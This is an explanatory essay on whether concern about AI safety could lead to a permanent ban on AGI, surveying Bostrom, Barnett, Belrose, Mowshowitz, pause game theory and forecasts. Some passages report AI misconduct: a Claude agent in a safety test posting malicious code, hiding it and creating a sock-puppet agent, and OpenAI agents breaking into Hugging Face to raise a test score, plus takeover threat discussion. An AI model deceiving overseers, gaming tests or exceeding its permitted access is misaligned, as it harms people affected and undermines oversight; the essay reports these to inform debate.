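# Could concern about AI safety lead to a permanent ban on AGI, and how likely is that?

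## What a permanent ban on AGI would be, and what counts as overshoot

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A permanent ban on AGI would be a prohibition that nobody ever lifts, evades or breaks, so humanity never builds such a system. Many researchers, and lately some politicians, think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and a number of them want governments to forbid it. Most of the debate over AI safety is about doing too little to prevent extinction. A smaller debate, largely among people who take the danger seriously, is about doing too much. Alarm might grow until governments outlaw advanced AI, and later governments might never undo the decision.

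Overshoot is so much caution about advanced AI that humanity never builds it, or builds it long after waiting has stopped helping. Undershoot is the opposite error, where developers build it before anyone can make it safe. A permanent ban would be a much worse overshoot than a long delay. A fifty-year delay that made nothing safer would be harmful, mainly to the people who died in the meantime, but humanity would still get the technology.

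### What AGI means in late 2026

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. It goes a step beyond AGI, though people often confuse the two. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser distinguishes how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do much else. The first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

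Where AGI begins is harder to settle. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It splits human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. A score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both scoring zero at storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now well out of date. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the human standard because human minds are specialised, so matching one proves little about generality.

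The models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. Neither man offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results are uneven. It scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It needs fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Within days of the release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The company says a stronger internal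 model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such evidence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has held since 2023 that language models are already AGI. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would reason better than people do after reading far less. A ban on AGI would be at least three years late by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but could still come before AGI by Bach's.

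Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" leaves the difficulty in place, because calls for a ban define superintelligence differently. The preamble of a public statement from October 2025, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), refers to AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), by US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, sets the bar at matching humans across a broad range of tasks, which is much nearer to AGI and arguably describes products already on sale. A ban that used the first definition would leave AGI legal, while one that used the second could prohibit it.

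### How a ban could be a catastrophe without killing anyone

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second kind is what matters for bans. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a global surveillance dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow. People would go on living, but most of what humanity could have achieved would be lost for good. A situation like this, which sustains itself and is very hard to leave, is called a lock-in. The loss has to be permanent, so on Bostrom's account a civilisation that collapses and recovers after a thousand years may not have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though it suffered terribly.

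The argument for putting a permanent ban in the same class starts from humanity's potential, meaning all the good futures it could still reach. According to the argument, most of the best ones depend on advanced AI, for example to cure ageing and disease or to defend against new biological weapons, so a ban that never ended would close them off. No deaths would appear to result from the ban, because people who died for lack of a cure would die of the same things that kill people now.

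Whether a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on whether the best futures need advanced AI. Bostrom is confident that they do, and told UnHerd that all the paths to really great futures lead through machine superintelligence. Someone who thinks humanity could achieve most of the same things through slower science and narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task), given a few more centuries, will see a permanent ban as a loss, perhaps a large one, but not as an existential catastrophe.

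The concept of existential catastrophe is also less settled than the short definition suggests. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge by how history turns out or by the prospects at the time. A ban could be a catastrophe from the day its repeal became very unlikely if we judge by prospects, but if we judge by outcomes, nobody could be sure until history had ended.

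### Kinds of pause and ban

People use "pause" and "ban" loosely. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, researchers and activists who all thought AI was dangerous could not agree on what a pause was (Scott Alexander, *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

A pause is a halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) that is intended to be temporary. A fixed pause ends on a set date. The usual example is the open letter of March 2023, although it set a minimum length and no maximum. It asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", as quoted in a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026).

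A conditional pause ends when its condition is met. The October 2025 statement, announced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. How long such a pause lasts depends a good deal on who can meet the condition. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI. Congress could do that with one law, whereas nobody can simply decide that a scientific consensus exists.

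An indefinite ban has no expiry date, but it may not be permanent, and its supporters may not want it to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

A de facto ban is a set of rules that allows a technology on paper but is so strict that nobody builds it. Alexander's example is nuclear power in the United States, where new projects nearly stopped although Congress never voted to forbid them. He says the regulator set up in 1975 approved no plant until 2023, which overstates the case, because utilities kept finishing reactors they had begun earlier.

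A permanent ban is one that nobody ever lifts, evades or breaks. A hypothetical example is a world treaty against AGI that still held when the last humans died. No existing ban is certain to be permanent, because it might still fail, so the word "permanent" in a law is only a statement of intent. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, but a later Congress could repeal their act, so they are proposing an indefinite ban.

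### What would have to happen for nobody ever to build AGI

A ban would keep AGI out of the world permanently only if governments adopted it before AGI existed, it bound every state able to build AGI, and it never ended. People can easily mistake meeting one of these conditions for meeting the others, for instance by treating a vote in one parliament as most of the way to a world without AGI.

Governments may have little time to ban AGI before it is built. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts come from one small group, the AI Futures Project, which has just revised them sharply. If they are even roughly right, governments have a year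 or two to adopt a ban before such systems exist. After that, they would have to make developers destroy existing systems and would also have to find any copies.

A permanent ban would have to bind every state capable of building AGI, and a treaty does little to stop a government that signs it and builds in secret. More states would become capable as chips became cheaper and training methods more efficient. Alexander argues that at some point, perhaps decades away, a laptop would be enough to build AGI. Every later generation would also have to keep the ban, since a single lapse through repeal, war or evasion would turn it into a long delay.

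In terms of probability, the chance of a permanent ban is

P(adopted in time) × P(binds every capable state, given adoption) × P(never ends, given both).

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If each of the three factors were one half, for illustration, the product would be one in eight. But multiplying three separate guesses may give too low an estimate, because the events are probably linked. A disaster that frightened one government into a ban would frighten others too, and might keep them frightened for a long time.

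A ban is partial if some capable states stay outside it, and it may then move AGI work to other countries rather than stop it. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join labs based in non-participating countries, many of them working remotely, and that the governments there would invest heavily to get ahead. If she is right, AGI would still arrive but less careful developers would build it, so a policy adopted out of great caution would end in undershoot. How much work would move is uncertain, and David Manheim, who favoured a pause with a regulator, thought that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims.

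### How much caution is too much

Calling caution excessive assumes there is a right amount, and people disagree widely about what that is. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to calculate it by weighing the chance that superintelligence kills everyone against the deaths that accumulate while humanity waits, counting only people alive today. For most inputs the best delay is short, typically less than ten years when waiting helps at all. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes next to no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom also cites his 2003 result that, when all future generations are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

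The same policy can therefore be too cautious by one person's standards and not cautious enough by another's. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios in *First look* (2026). That would be overshoot on many of Bostrom's settings, but Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably consider 2040 much too soon. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead* (2026), reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

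Manheim was convinced after the 2023 debate that the vast majority of such differences are about predictions, with optimists about making AI safe opposing a pause and pessimists supporting one. That seems right for much of the disagreement, but Bostrom's two results suggest that values matter too. People who accept the same estimate of the risk can still reach different answers if they disagree about whether people not yet born should count.

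There are three main views. The first, which Bostrom expressed in 2023, is that fear of AI could lead to a permanent ban and that this would be a disaster. The second is that overshoot is possible but undershoot is a much more likely error, because the pressure to build AGI is so strong. The third is that a very long or even permanent ban would be the right policy.

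## The view that fear of AI could end in a permanent ban

Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In November 2023 he told UnHerd he had begun to worry that attention to the dangers had grown so quickly that it might overshoot, leaving the world in what he called a "permafrost", where nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year earlier. He still thought people should be slightly more worried than they were, but he wanted concern to stop rising at that point.

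These positions are consistent if concern keeps growing, since it could then be too low in 2023 and much too high a few years later. Bostrom attributed the change in public debate mainly to technical progress, because people had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and seen the improvement for themselves. If he was right, better models would keep raising alarm even if no one campaigned for it.

### Stigma and herd behaviour

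Bostrom expected social pressure against AI to come before any law. He said people like to move in herds, and he feared a "big stampede to say negative things about AI". He thought the stigma might become so strong that nobody could say anything good about AI, and that something close to a permanent ban might follow.

He didn't spell out the steps in between, but they are fairly easy to fill in. Stigma hurts the reputation of people who defend AI in public, so they go quiet. Politicians then hear mostly from opponents and find it safer to support a ban than to question it. Worryingly, nothing then corrects a mistaken ban. Legislators who ban AI because they put the risk at 20% have a reason to lift the ban if the estimate falls to 1%, but those who ban it because it has become shameful don't, and few researchers would want to produce the new estimate.

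Bostrom draws a similar distinction in his 2026 paper on timing. He thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. The risk also depends on who pauses. If the leading developer slows down alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, while a government can keep a moratorium going for longer. A tightly enforced international prohibition is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. This is a problem for supporters of a worldwide pause, since stopping development everywhere makes the pause effective but also harder to end.

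There is little evidence that opinion would stampede toward a ban. In the interview, Bostrom gave no example of a technology that was abandoned because of stigma. Herd behavior can also favor AI, as when companies and governments rush to build it because their rivals are doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that attitudes stay fixed for as long as Bostrom's argument requires. Stigma could plausibly produce a ban, but keeping one in place for centuries would take much more than stigma.

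### Did Bostrom recant?

Some of the press thought Bostrom had changed sides, and The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* (2023) called the interview an "about-face". The article conceded that Bostrom still considered concern too low, but criticised him for thinking a permanent ban less likely than AI turning against humanity. It treats the dangers of superintelligence as fiction and argues that alarm about nuclear power and genetic engineering has already done great harm. People who think almost all caution about superintelligence is excessive can therefore fear a ban without sharing Bostrom's fear of AI.

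Mowshowitz answered this kind of coverage in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023). He pointed out that roughly the first 80% of the conversation was about the dangers of AI. In the passage that caused the excitement, he counted four main claims:

- Never building AGI would be a tragedy.
- There is now a small chance of that happening.
- Bostrom regrets having focused exclusively on the risks.
- AGI could help to prevent existential catastrophes from biology or nanotechnology.

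Of the views Bostrom expressed, Mowshowitz found only the regret unusual among the people he knew who worried about extinction, and he couldn't see the reason for it. He argued that if concern was still too low in late 2023, Bostrom had been right to raise it in the years before. He agreed that never building AGI would be tragic, but thought it far less tragic than everyone dying. If those were the only choices, he would choose never to build it.

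Mowshowitz seems right that this was not a recantation, because the interviewee also said there should be more concern than there is now.

### Why the order of technologies matters

Bostrom's main argument against waiting too long for AI is that other dangerous technologies could arrive first. He would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If humanity first develops very advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), and only then superintelligence, it has to survive three separate risks, each of which could kill everyone. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, Bostrom expects it to deal with the other two dangers, so humanity only has to survive the risk from superintelligence itself.

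Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Say the chance of extinction is 10% from biotechnology, 10% from nanotechnology and 20% from AI. The chances of survival are then

AI last: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

AI first: 0.8

Developing AI first, although it is the most dangerous technology, raises the chance of survival from 65% to 80%. Safe superintelligence would remove the later risks, whereas surviving biotechnology would not make AI safer. Even if superintelligence only halved each of the other risks, the chance of survival with AI first would be about 72%.

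Bostrom added the caveat that humanity needs time to prepare for AI. The calculation above assumes that AI is just as dangerous whenever it arrives. If safety research makes progress in the meantime, AI will be less dangerous when it arrives, and waiting looks better. With these numbers, the risk from AI would have to fall from 20% to about 1% before the two orders were equally risky. But if the risk from AI today were 50%, it would only have to fall to about 38%. A person who thinks AI is very dangerous can therefore accept Bostrom's whole argument and still want to wait. Bostrom himself concluded only that people should ask which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, instead of asking whether a technology is good or bad.

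The argument is also weaker against a permanent ban than it first appears. On the same invented numbers, a world that never builds AI faces only the other two risks and survives them with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, slightly better than if it built AI first. To show that a permanent ban is worse for survival, Bostrom has to assume that dangers keep arising, and he does seem to expect this. He told UnHerd that civilisation would be unlikely to stay on track if humanity decided to wait a thousand years, and that synthetic biology might kill everyone before we had taken the risk of building AI.

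Suppose the risk of extinction from everything except AI were a constant 0.1% a year (another invented figure). The chance of surviving would fall below 80% after about 220 years and would be 37% after a thousand. A ban would then look reasonable for a century or two but terrible in the long run. This assumes the yearly risk stays constant, but people might find ways to lower it without AGI, such as better vaccines or tighter control of dangerous laboratories. Mowshowitz accepts that AGI could help with these dangers. But unless AI speeds up synthetic biology or nanotechnology, he expects it to be decades before either worries him more than nuclear war does.

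Bostrom's other reason for opposing a permanent ban, that the best futures need superintelligence, would still apply if a ban made humanity perfectly safe.

### Three routes into a ban

Bostrom described a public mood that might lead to a ban, but said little about how governments would impose one. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, addressed this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10–50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. His estimate includes pauses that eventually end. He discussed a pause that never ends separately, and did not find it particularly plausible.

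Governments could write an indefinite ban on AGI into law out of a broad fear of AI, like the fear many people have of human cloning or of editing genes that children inherit. Legislators would intend the ban to be indefinite, so this outcome would not require anyone to make a mistake or break a promise.

A short pause could also turn into a ban. Barnett cites Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then made it part of a wider plan to close all its nuclear plants. He expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, partly because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

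Finally, regulators could impose a de facto ban by making the rules too strict. Like Scott Alexander, Barnett uses the example of American nuclear power, and argues that capacity has barely grown since 1990 partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules without obvious limit. The equivalent for AI might be a law requiring developers to prove a system safe before releasing it. That sounds moderate, and many legislators who would never vote for a ban might vote for it.

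The three routes need different amounts of political support. An explicit ban needs a majority that wants one. A pause that governments keep extending needs a majority only for a short pause, and inertia can do the rest. Strict rules need only a general feeling that safety standards should be high. A country could therefore end up with an indefinite ban that most of its legislators never wanted. But each route leads to a ban in only one country, and others could keep developing AGI. Barnett accepted this, and thought a lasting worldwide pause would probably require a world government that used intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

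One commenter on Barnett's essay objected that he had misunderstood the aim, which was to restrict dangerous AI permanently while letting developers build any system they could show to be safe. Barnett replied that he would be happy with such permanent rules if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the commenter's policy amounts to ordinary regulation if developers can meet the safety standard and to Barnett's third route if they can't.

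### When other groups take over a safety pause

People who ask for a temporary pause don't control what happens to it afterwards. Barnett warned that others might "hijack" a pause and keep it going for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs or preferring things as they are.

This is probably his strongest point, because people's reasons for supporting a pause affect when it can end. Researchers who want a pause for safety have a reason to end it once they know how to build safe systems, but workers who want to protect their jobs do not. Employers would be more willing to use safe and reliable AI, so it would threaten more jobs than dangerous AI would. Progress on safety could therefore satisfy the researchers while making the workers more determined to keep the ban.

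Barnett also expected the demands to grow. He wrote that people in the AI risk community almost never called for immediate strict regulation before 2022, but that such calls were common by 2023. He thought the main causes were improvements in AI and growing public attention, and he expected both to continue.

Recent American politics may offer an example of such an alliance. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht connects the growing demonstrations for a pause with a bill to stop the building of data centres, introduced by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Leicht opposes a pause and sees the bill as a form of one, because frontier AI needs the data centres. The bill shows that politicians have adopted a measure safety campaigners can welcome, but not that they have taken it over. Congress would have to pass the bill before anyone could see who fought to keep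 it.

### Whether they have changed their minds

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom still warns that a pause sold as brief could turn into a "de facto permaban". This is the last of fourteen ways he thinks a pause, or the campaign for one, might backfire. Some of the others would lead to too little caution. For example, if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help. He also thinks competition would probably stop governments from postponing superintelligence forever. He is more worried about cases where one actor dominates, or where an international body has wide discretion over timing.

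Bostrom's emphasis has changed since 2023, when he asked for slightly more concern. In 2026 he sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down briefly before deploying it fully. Häggström objects to this as acceleration. Bostrom defends the paper by saying that it covers only part of the question, since he set aside a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he says he may never finish. He also says that the paper does not support any particular policy on its own. The paper therefore does not show that he now wants less concern about AI overall.

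Nora Belrose takes a related view in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which cites Barnett's essay. She worries less about losing the benefits of AI than about how governments would enforce a pause. She argues that enforcement would require global institutions that make a permanent worldwide tyranny unacceptably likely, and she counts such a tyranny as an existential risk in itself.

Barnett has moved much further than Bostrom. In 2023 he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He said nobody had yet solved the problem of deploying AGI safely, and he was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for powerful systems. By January 2026, when he published *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he had sided with those who want to speed AI up. He would still accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction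 by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point.

He does not expect such a bargain to be offered in practice. He now thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. He also thinks delay would do little to reduce the risk, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use. In 2023 much of his case against a pause was that it might never end, but he would now oppose most pauses even if he were certain they would end on time.

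## The view that too little caution is the likelier error

In his 2023 reply to the coverage of Bostrom, Mowshowitz agreed that a permanent ban was possible, but he thought it would be incredibly hard to get everyone to pause and about as hard to keep them paused indefinitely. People who take this view accept that never building AGI would be a loss. They think a permanent ban is unlikely because companies and governments have strong reasons to keep going and because AGI may arrive before anyone can ban it. They would rather work on the danger they think is close, which is that AGI will be built with too little caution.

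### Why each developer continues while others stop

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

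Two developers, A and B, which could be companies or states, can each pause or continue. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too but 4 by continuing, because it takes the lead. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. This happens even if neither is reckless or thinks that AI is safe.

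For a joint pause to be stable, something in the game has to change, such as the addition of a penalty. Suppose a developer that breaks the agreement loses 2 points if inspectors catch it. Continuing alone is then worth 4 minus twice the chance of detection, which falls below 3 once that chance is above 50%. This is why proposals for a pause emphasise inspection. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making anyone safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with verification. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly says that the leading labs would have to take part and that there would have to be a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa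 told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

Fear can also change the payoffs. If A and B come to believe that a developer racing ahead would probably lose control of its own AI, continuing alone might be worth only 2.5. Each developer would then do best to pause if the other pauses, but still do best to continue if the other continues. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Two frightened developers who don't trust each other could therefore keep racing.

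Repeating the game also helps, at least in theory, because each side can threaten to resume for good once the other cheats. A side that cheats gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat deters cheating if the chance of a further round is always at least one half. It fails if a side can cheat and win outright before the other responds, and fast AI progress makes that more likely.

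The argument from incentives is strong as long as there are serious rivals. It is much weaker if one company or state gets far ahead, because no rival would then be close enough to take advantage if the leader stopped. Bostrom's worry about a dominant actor concerns this case, and the payoff table provides no argument against it.

### Governments may run out of time

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies most on an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, although it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up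 that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

They then tried several ways of projecting when AI could replace the best human researchers. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods extend the same recent acceleration, so they are less independent than they look. The group is also unsure why its earlier model was so wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months, and forecasts this changeable could move later again.

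Even if AGI arrives two years later than forecast, there would be little time to ban it. Before AGI existed, the United States would have to pass a law, reach an agreement with China and set up inspections that both sides trusted. On this argument, people who expect AGI to take decades have the most reason to fear a permanent ban, because governments would have that long to impose one. Lifland and his colleagues expect AGI soon and want more caution. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

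### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Anthropic has recently shown how far a worried company will slow down by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time for safety research. But he does not support a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

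*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from the second essay announcing a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months.

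The six-week delay probably sets back dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median of 2–3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is smaller because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so the run will presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

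Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days, which would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5–5 months respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds similar delays for superintelligence, of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. It attributes these short delays to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

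All these figures come from one model, which had just failed to predict the pace of progress, so "2–3 days" is at best a rough estimate. They also leave some things out, such as Anthropic moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which Roger Dearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. But the measures together fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, even though Anthropic is one of the companies that have argued most publicly for slowing down.

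### Christiano's warning

The view that too little caution is a near-term danger gained a prominent supporter in November 2026. Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the risk at something like a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow development down.

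Part of his reasoning is that a model in training learns to get a high score, which is different from learning to help people, and that models are getting better at gaming the grading. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) recounts his example, a test of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When the human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

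He also expects progress to speed up. He argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and that machine learning is similar to mathematics. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). But it also gets far more money and attention, and he sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

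The third reason bears most directly on bans. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that slowing down in the middle of a rapid acceleration would be risky, because the labs can't protect their models or methods from theft. A dangerous system that a company held back might leak, or China might steal it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's advice as pausing algorithmic progress until the labs can secure their weights and research secrets. If Christiano is right, restraint gets harder the longer developers wait, so a late ban is less likely to work than an early one.

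The three-year figure is one expert's judgement, and Mowshowitz (2026), surveying such predictions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also covers the many sceptics. The sock-puppet case shows that a model can deceive people in pursuit of a task, but it falls far short of showing that a model could overpower a government. The argument about theft assumes much less. It holds even if a takeover is unlikely, as long as the models are worth stealing.

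### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose also thinks a lasting pause is unlikely, but she sees this as a reason to oppose one. In 2023 she put the risk of extinction-level disaster from badly aligned AI at only 1–2%. She expected a pause to drive some work abroad and some into illegal labs in the pausing countries, and she thought these labs would care less about safety than legal ones. She opposed even a pause enforced worldwide, because she feared the enforcement would lead to tyranny.

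She also doubted that safety researchers would make good use of the time. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI system to study, and in her view their theorising achieved very little. She expected a pause to return them to that kind of work. Amodei also thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. But he thinks this has changed completely, and calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. Her point about research is now much weaker, because researchers could study powerful models during a pause.

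Her prediction that work would move elsewhere is harder to judge, because no country has tried a long pause. David Manheim accused her of attacking a straw man. He wanted national rules as a step towards an international regime, and pointed out that the world had mostly contained nuclear weapons without a global dictatorship. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap did not mean a global agreement would follow. Such an agreement would leave few places for the work to go, but without one, countries that had paused would be in the worst position in the payoff table, facing a rival that continued.

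### Could a shock change policy quickly?

The best objection to this view is that governments and companies can change course within weeks of an alarming incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to improve their score. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. When he published his proposal in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed it the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The US government had already taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June.

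So a ban could come much faster than ordinary legislation does, and a shortage of time is not a good reason to rule one out. But these examples were all brief or partial. The government's withdrawal lasted twenty days. The US and Chinese governments did not join the companies in September, and the companies supported slower progress, not a halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

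A shock mostly works by making developers more afraid, which lowers the value of continuing alone. It does not give them a way to check on each other, and training and installing inspectors takes longer than signing a decree. There has been some progress on checking and communication: Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of employees, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A shock in two years might therefore lead to a firmer agreement than a shock today would. It might also have the opposite effect, if a government saw what AI could do and decided it had to have the most powerful version.

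People who expect dangerous AI soon should also expect more frightening incidents soon, and these would be the most likely cause of a panicked ban. The July break-in did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. On their own premises, overshoot is somewhat more likely than they suggest, at least in the form of a sudden national ban.

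A permanent worldwide ban is still much less likely, since a shock would have to frighten every capable state and the fear, or the institutions it created, would have to last. But there is reason to think about overshoot now, because legislators who wrote a ban within a few weeks of a disaster would have little time to decide how it should end and would probably use whatever text somebody had already drafted.

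## The view that a very long or permanent ban would be right

Several such drafts already exist. Their supporters would not consider a ban lasting decades too long, because they expect AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone or end human control of the future. They disagree about what should end the ban, and only a few want the permanent ban that Bostrom fears.

### A ban until people are smarter

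Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a very long or permanent ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line, so they can't simply look up which goals a model has acquired. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Researchers would therefore have to succeed the first time, and the two don't think today's researchers can.

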